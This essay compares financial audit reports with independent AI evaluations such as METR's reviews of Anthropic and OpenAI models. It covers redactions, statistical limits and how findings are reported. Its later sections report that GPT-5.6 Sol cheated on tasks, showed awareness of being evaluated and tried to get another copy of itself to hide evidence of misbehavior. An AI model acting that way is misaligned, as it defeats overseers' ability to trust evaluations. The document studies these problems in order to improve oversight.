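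Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would not have shown that the risk was low. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to discuss their replies. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

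METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because of METR's own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. A pass/fail report would have recorded a pass without these reasons.

METR published two versions of the review. One covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the other allows for the correction METR expected Anthropic to make about the missing answer. When a company corrects its accounts after an auditor objects, shareholders normally see only the corrected figure, whereas METR's readers could also see the mistake.

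The most ambitious of these exercises took place inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

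A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KPMG graded its findings on Rolls-Royce in a similar way, where an estimate could be acceptable but mildly optimistic.

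### Who controls the text

METR usually states what the developer let it see and what power the developer had over the report. In October 2026, for example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report and that their review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, was "relatively lightweight".

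| METR report | Evidence | Developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk report (May 2026) | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The model, its reasoning and a questionnaire | Review and approve; could block conclusions that depended on private information | No change to conclusions or tone |
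| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Eleven weeks of work, interviews and internal data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

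METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions. Audit reports contain no equivalent warning, although auditors show drafts to the company and may negotiate the wording.

The November report was based on the deepest access and was the most heavily redacted. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the redactions were made to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That requires a lot of trust, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

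Evaluators can also list what they removed from a report. After METR published its 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that the cuts were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He added that none of the cuts had affected the conclusions.

An evaluator's statement that the developer changed nothing important in its report is useful, but the evaluator may still have censored itself. An auditor that depends on a company for fees has a reason to soften its criticism, and so does an evaluator that depends on a developer for access. METR's criticism of the February risk report suggests that this pressure has not silenced METR. The pressure may be stronger for evaluators with fewer supporters or with paying clients.

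### What rules and proposals ask for

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, together with any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The public may get only a summary of the developer's report.

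*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims using private information and examine the whole company instead of a single model. Each report would cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

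The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which Brundage and colleagues say is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Financial audit opinions always give reasonable assurance, so investors learn nothing by comparing the level across companies. Under the proposal, the level would vary, so a reader would need to know it before giving any weight to the conclusion.

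Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish summarised or redacted reports while boards, executives and sometimes regulators received the full version. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but this arrangement resembles the one behind complaints about pass/fail audit reports, in which the audit committee heard about the difficult judgments and shareholders did not. A summary could repeat that problem unless a rule sets out what it must keep. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know evaluation work well but could also gain from more demand for it.

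Developers have a more detailed checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, to give outsiders enough information to judge the quality of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three developers' reports from spring 2025.

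STREAM covers what developers write, but outside evaluators could use the same criteria. Experience with ISA 701 suggests that boilerplate can satisfy a list of requirements. STREAM's examples may therefore help evaluators more than its checklist, since they show how much detail is enough.

The United States has set a date for hiring AI auditors before settling what they will report. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls a month later, by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The agreement is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First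 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and the Reuters story mentions no duty to publish the auditors' reports.

If outside AI evaluators report only to board committees, the public will know less than shareholders did under the old audit report, which at least contained an opinion. If they publish, the first reports will probably shape later ones, because within a few years American financial auditors copied each other's wording and the number of critical audit matters they reported.

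### The parts of an audit report in an AI evaluation

An evaluator could use most of the expanded audit report with little change.

| Expanded audit report | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Opinion on the statements as a whole | Overall conclusion about a named model version and a stated threshold |
| Scope of the audit | Tests run, safeguards on or off, access, staff time, and the developer's power over the text |
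| Materiality | The smallest effect that would matter, and the smallest the tests could detect |
| Key or critical audit matter | One of the few judgments that were hardest or mattered most |
| Why the matter was significant | Why reasonable evaluators could disagree about it |
| How the audit addressed it | What the evaluator did |
| Key observation | What the evaluator found, including the distance from the threshold |
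| Reference to the company's note | Reference to the passage where the developer discusses the same question |

Materiality needs the most adaptation. An auditor can plan enough work to find material errors, but an evaluator may not be able to, because expert volunteers are scarce and long tests are expensive. The evaluator should therefore publish both the smallest effect that would matter and the smallest effect its tests could reliably detect. If the second is larger, a finding of no effect does not rule out an effect that matters.

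Suppose an evaluator asks 80 people to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Half of them may use the model and half may use only the internet. If 30% of the internet group succeed, the smallest improvement that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.29

The trial could reliably detect an effect only if the model raised the success rate from 30% to about 59%. A report that "the model gave no significant help" would be accurate even if the model had raised the true rate to 45%. A reader who cares about an increase of that size needs to know that the trial would probably have missed it.

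The same problem arises when evaluators run a model repeatedly on one task. If the model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a criminal who made another 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests can also be too easy. METR's tasks could not reliably measure a time horizon of 270 hours, so they could not show how capable a model with that score was. This problem has no close parallel in auditing, since an auditor can count a large sum of money as accurately as a small one. An evaluator should state the upper limit of what its tests can measure as well as the lower limit.

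The reference to the developer's own text may have more effect than anything else in the entry. American companies rewrote the notes that critical audit matters (CAMs) referred to. A developer that knew an evaluator would point readers to a particular page might likewise improve that page first, as METR expected Anthropic to do after reading its draft.

### An invented entry

In this invented example, a developer's policy treats a model as dangerous if it can take over a company's computer network in at least 50% of attempts without human help. An outside evaluator has tested a new model. It could write:

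> Assessing the model's cyber capabilities required significant judgment. We tested the model in realistic environments, used appropriate methods to draw out its abilities, and consulted experts. We found no evidence that the model exceeds the developer's threshold.

Or it could write:

> The hardest question was whether an attacker with more money would succeed more often than we did. We switched off the model's safeguards and ran it on a simulated company network that skilled testers had needed about 20 hours to take over. With $100 of computing per attempt, it succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts (25%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 40%). With $1,000 per attempt, it succeeded in 7 of 20 (35%, interval 18% to 57%). We conclude that the model was below the threshold at the lower budget. It was probably below it at the higher budget, but we cannot rule out a rate above 50%. We used only one network.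 The developer gives a result for the lower budget in section 4.2 of its model report and does not discuss larger budgets.

The first entry would fit almost any model that had passed a cyber test. Both entries support the overall conclusion that the evaluator has not shown the model to be over the threshold, but only the second shows that this conclusion depends on the attacker's budget and that the developer did not address this.

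Readers can also work out how many more attempts would be needed to settle the question. If the evaluator ran 60 more at the higher budget and the success rate stayed at 35%, the interval would narrow to between 25% and 46%, below the threshold. The extra attempts would cost up to $60,000. A government or an insurer might reasonably ask the developer to pay for them before releasing the model.

The specific entry describes the test and its results but omits anything that would help an attacker, including the weaknesses the model exploited and the instructions that made it most effective.

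### Lessons from the audit rules

The clearest lesson is to require evaluators to report findings. Most British and American auditors left them out when they had a choice, even though findings led the students in Elliott and colleagues' experiment to reward careful accounting.

METR publishes findings voluntarily, but it is a nonprofit that takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. The auditors that the six companies hire will probably want to be hired again. Few companies accepted KPMG's offer of graded findings, which shows that clients tend to refuse when they can. Before any testing starts, an evaluator and a developer should therefore agree on publishing the findings. A developer that expects bad findings could still opt out, because it usually has its own test results and can guess what the evaluator will find. Only a requirement that covers every developer would stop those with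 the most to hide from opting out.

A rule should also prevent findings that consist of a single word or stock phrase. Auditors who only call an estimate "acceptable" add little to a clean opinion, and "below the threshold" could become just as uninformative in AI evaluations. Evaluators should state how far below the threshold the model was, or explain why they could not tell.

Evaluators should publish the rule by which they select matters. The US rule selects by difficulty, so it can miss a large risk that is easy to measure, such as Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses. A better rule would select the judgments that would change the overall conclusion if they were wrong. How evaluators treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would qualify, because it moved the estimate from 11 hours to more than 270. An easy check would also qualify if everything else depended on it, as with Wirecard's cash. An example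 for evaluators is confirming that the version the developer supplied for testing was the one it planned to release.

This rule also has a weakness, because evaluators can rank only the judgments they know they are making and will miss any assumption that nobody has questioned. METR did something close to this when it chose five claims as the pillars of Anthropic's argument, with the advantage that readers can compare its choice with the original text.

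Requiring a fixed number of matters would encourage evaluators to pad their reports, while a vague threshold lets the number fall toward one, as it has in the United States. An easy safeguard would be to publish how many judgments the evaluator considered and how many it reported. If an evaluator considered 20 and reported one, readers could then ask about the rest.

The evaluator should also record why it left out each of the others. US auditors keep such a record, which PCAOB inspectors can read. AI evaluators have no inspectors, although Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee them. Until one exists, a second evaluator could read the record under the same confidentiality terms. The record should be reliably dated, since KPMG staff gave British inspectors false or misleading documents about the Carillion audit.

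Evaluators could also follow the best British reports in explaining why a matter no longer appears, as KPMG did when it dropped the tax matter from its next report on Compass. An evaluator that reported a concern about one model should explain in its report on the next model what became of that concern, so that readers do not take its absence as a sign of improvement.

### Where the comparison breaks down

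Auditors judge financial statements against accounting standards that thousands of companies share. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for when a model is safe enough, so they often judge it against the developer's own threshold. METR used OpenAI's framework for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's early warning threshold for the July models. Two developers could therefore both pass with models that pose very different risks, and a developer could pass more easily by loosening its threshold.

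This makes the overall conclusion less useful than a clean opinion and makes the description of the difficult judgments more useful. It also strengthens the PCAOB's argument that grades would be inconsistent without a common framework. METR defines each grade in its report, which is a reasonable substitute for a common framework within one evaluator's work but does not make grades comparable across evaluators.

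Some details are dangerous to publish. An auditor who reveals too much may embarrass a company or help its competitors, but an evaluator who explains exactly how a model helped someone design a weapon could help the next person do it. Revealing commercial secrets may also increase the risk by speeding up a rival's research. Developers can cite safety or commercial secrecy honestly, or use them as excuses to remove something awkward from a report, and readers can't tell which.

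Results are usually safer to publish than methods. An evaluator can often give a success rate, an interval and a comparison with human experts without describing how the model succeeded. If even the result is sensitive, a table of withheld evidence like METR's is a good fallback. A stronger safeguard would be to let someone other than the developer make the final decision on redactions, or at least to let a regulator read the full text.

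AI evaluations also go out of date much faster than companies' accounts, because models change quickly. A report on a balance sheet is still about the balance sheet date when it comes out three months later, but people read an AI evaluation to learn about the models in use now. METR's May review of the February risk report did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Its review of the July models came out 16 weeks after the date it covered. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. In the invented entry, the finding could lapse if the cost of computing halved or the developer gave the model new tools.

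Because AI models are released often, an evaluator that tests every new one could show a trend within months, while an investor needs several years of graded findings to see a company's estimates drift. But the tests have to stay comparable over those months, and they often don't. Anthropic relied on its survey of 16 employees because its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomy.

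The hardest difference is that an AI model may change its behavior when it is being evaluated. Managers may deceive a financial auditor, but an invoice does not change because the auditor examines it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed substantial awareness of the evaluation, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR took some comfort from having seen such crude behavior, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

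A clean result can therefore be more ambiguous than a clean sample of invoices, since a model may behave well because it is safe or because it recognises the test. Deciding which explanation is right may be the most important judgment in an evaluation, and the evaluator should report it even when everything else looks routine. METR says evaluators can't settle the question by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since taken a step towards such access by giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

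AI evaluators have more opportunity than auditors to tell readers something new. Expanded audit reports mostly named risks that investors already knew about. The public has fewer sources of information about AI models, especially those that a developer uses internally but has not released. Investors could have read about Rolls-Royce's contract accounting in the notes to its financial statements, but outsiders had no comparable way to learn that Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

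The advantage is smaller for public models. Thousands of people test them within days of release, and METR relied on months of public use when it judged Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator with limited time would probably add more by examining unreleased models and internal safeguards than by repeating tests that anyone could run.

A report can be uninformative even when its readers have few other sources. Expanded audit reports did little to inform investors in small British companies, which had little other coverage. AI evaluators could likewise fail readers who have few other sources if their reports come to rely on standard wording. This would be harder to notice than it was with audit reports, because most AI developers have no share price that reacts on the day an evaluation comes out.
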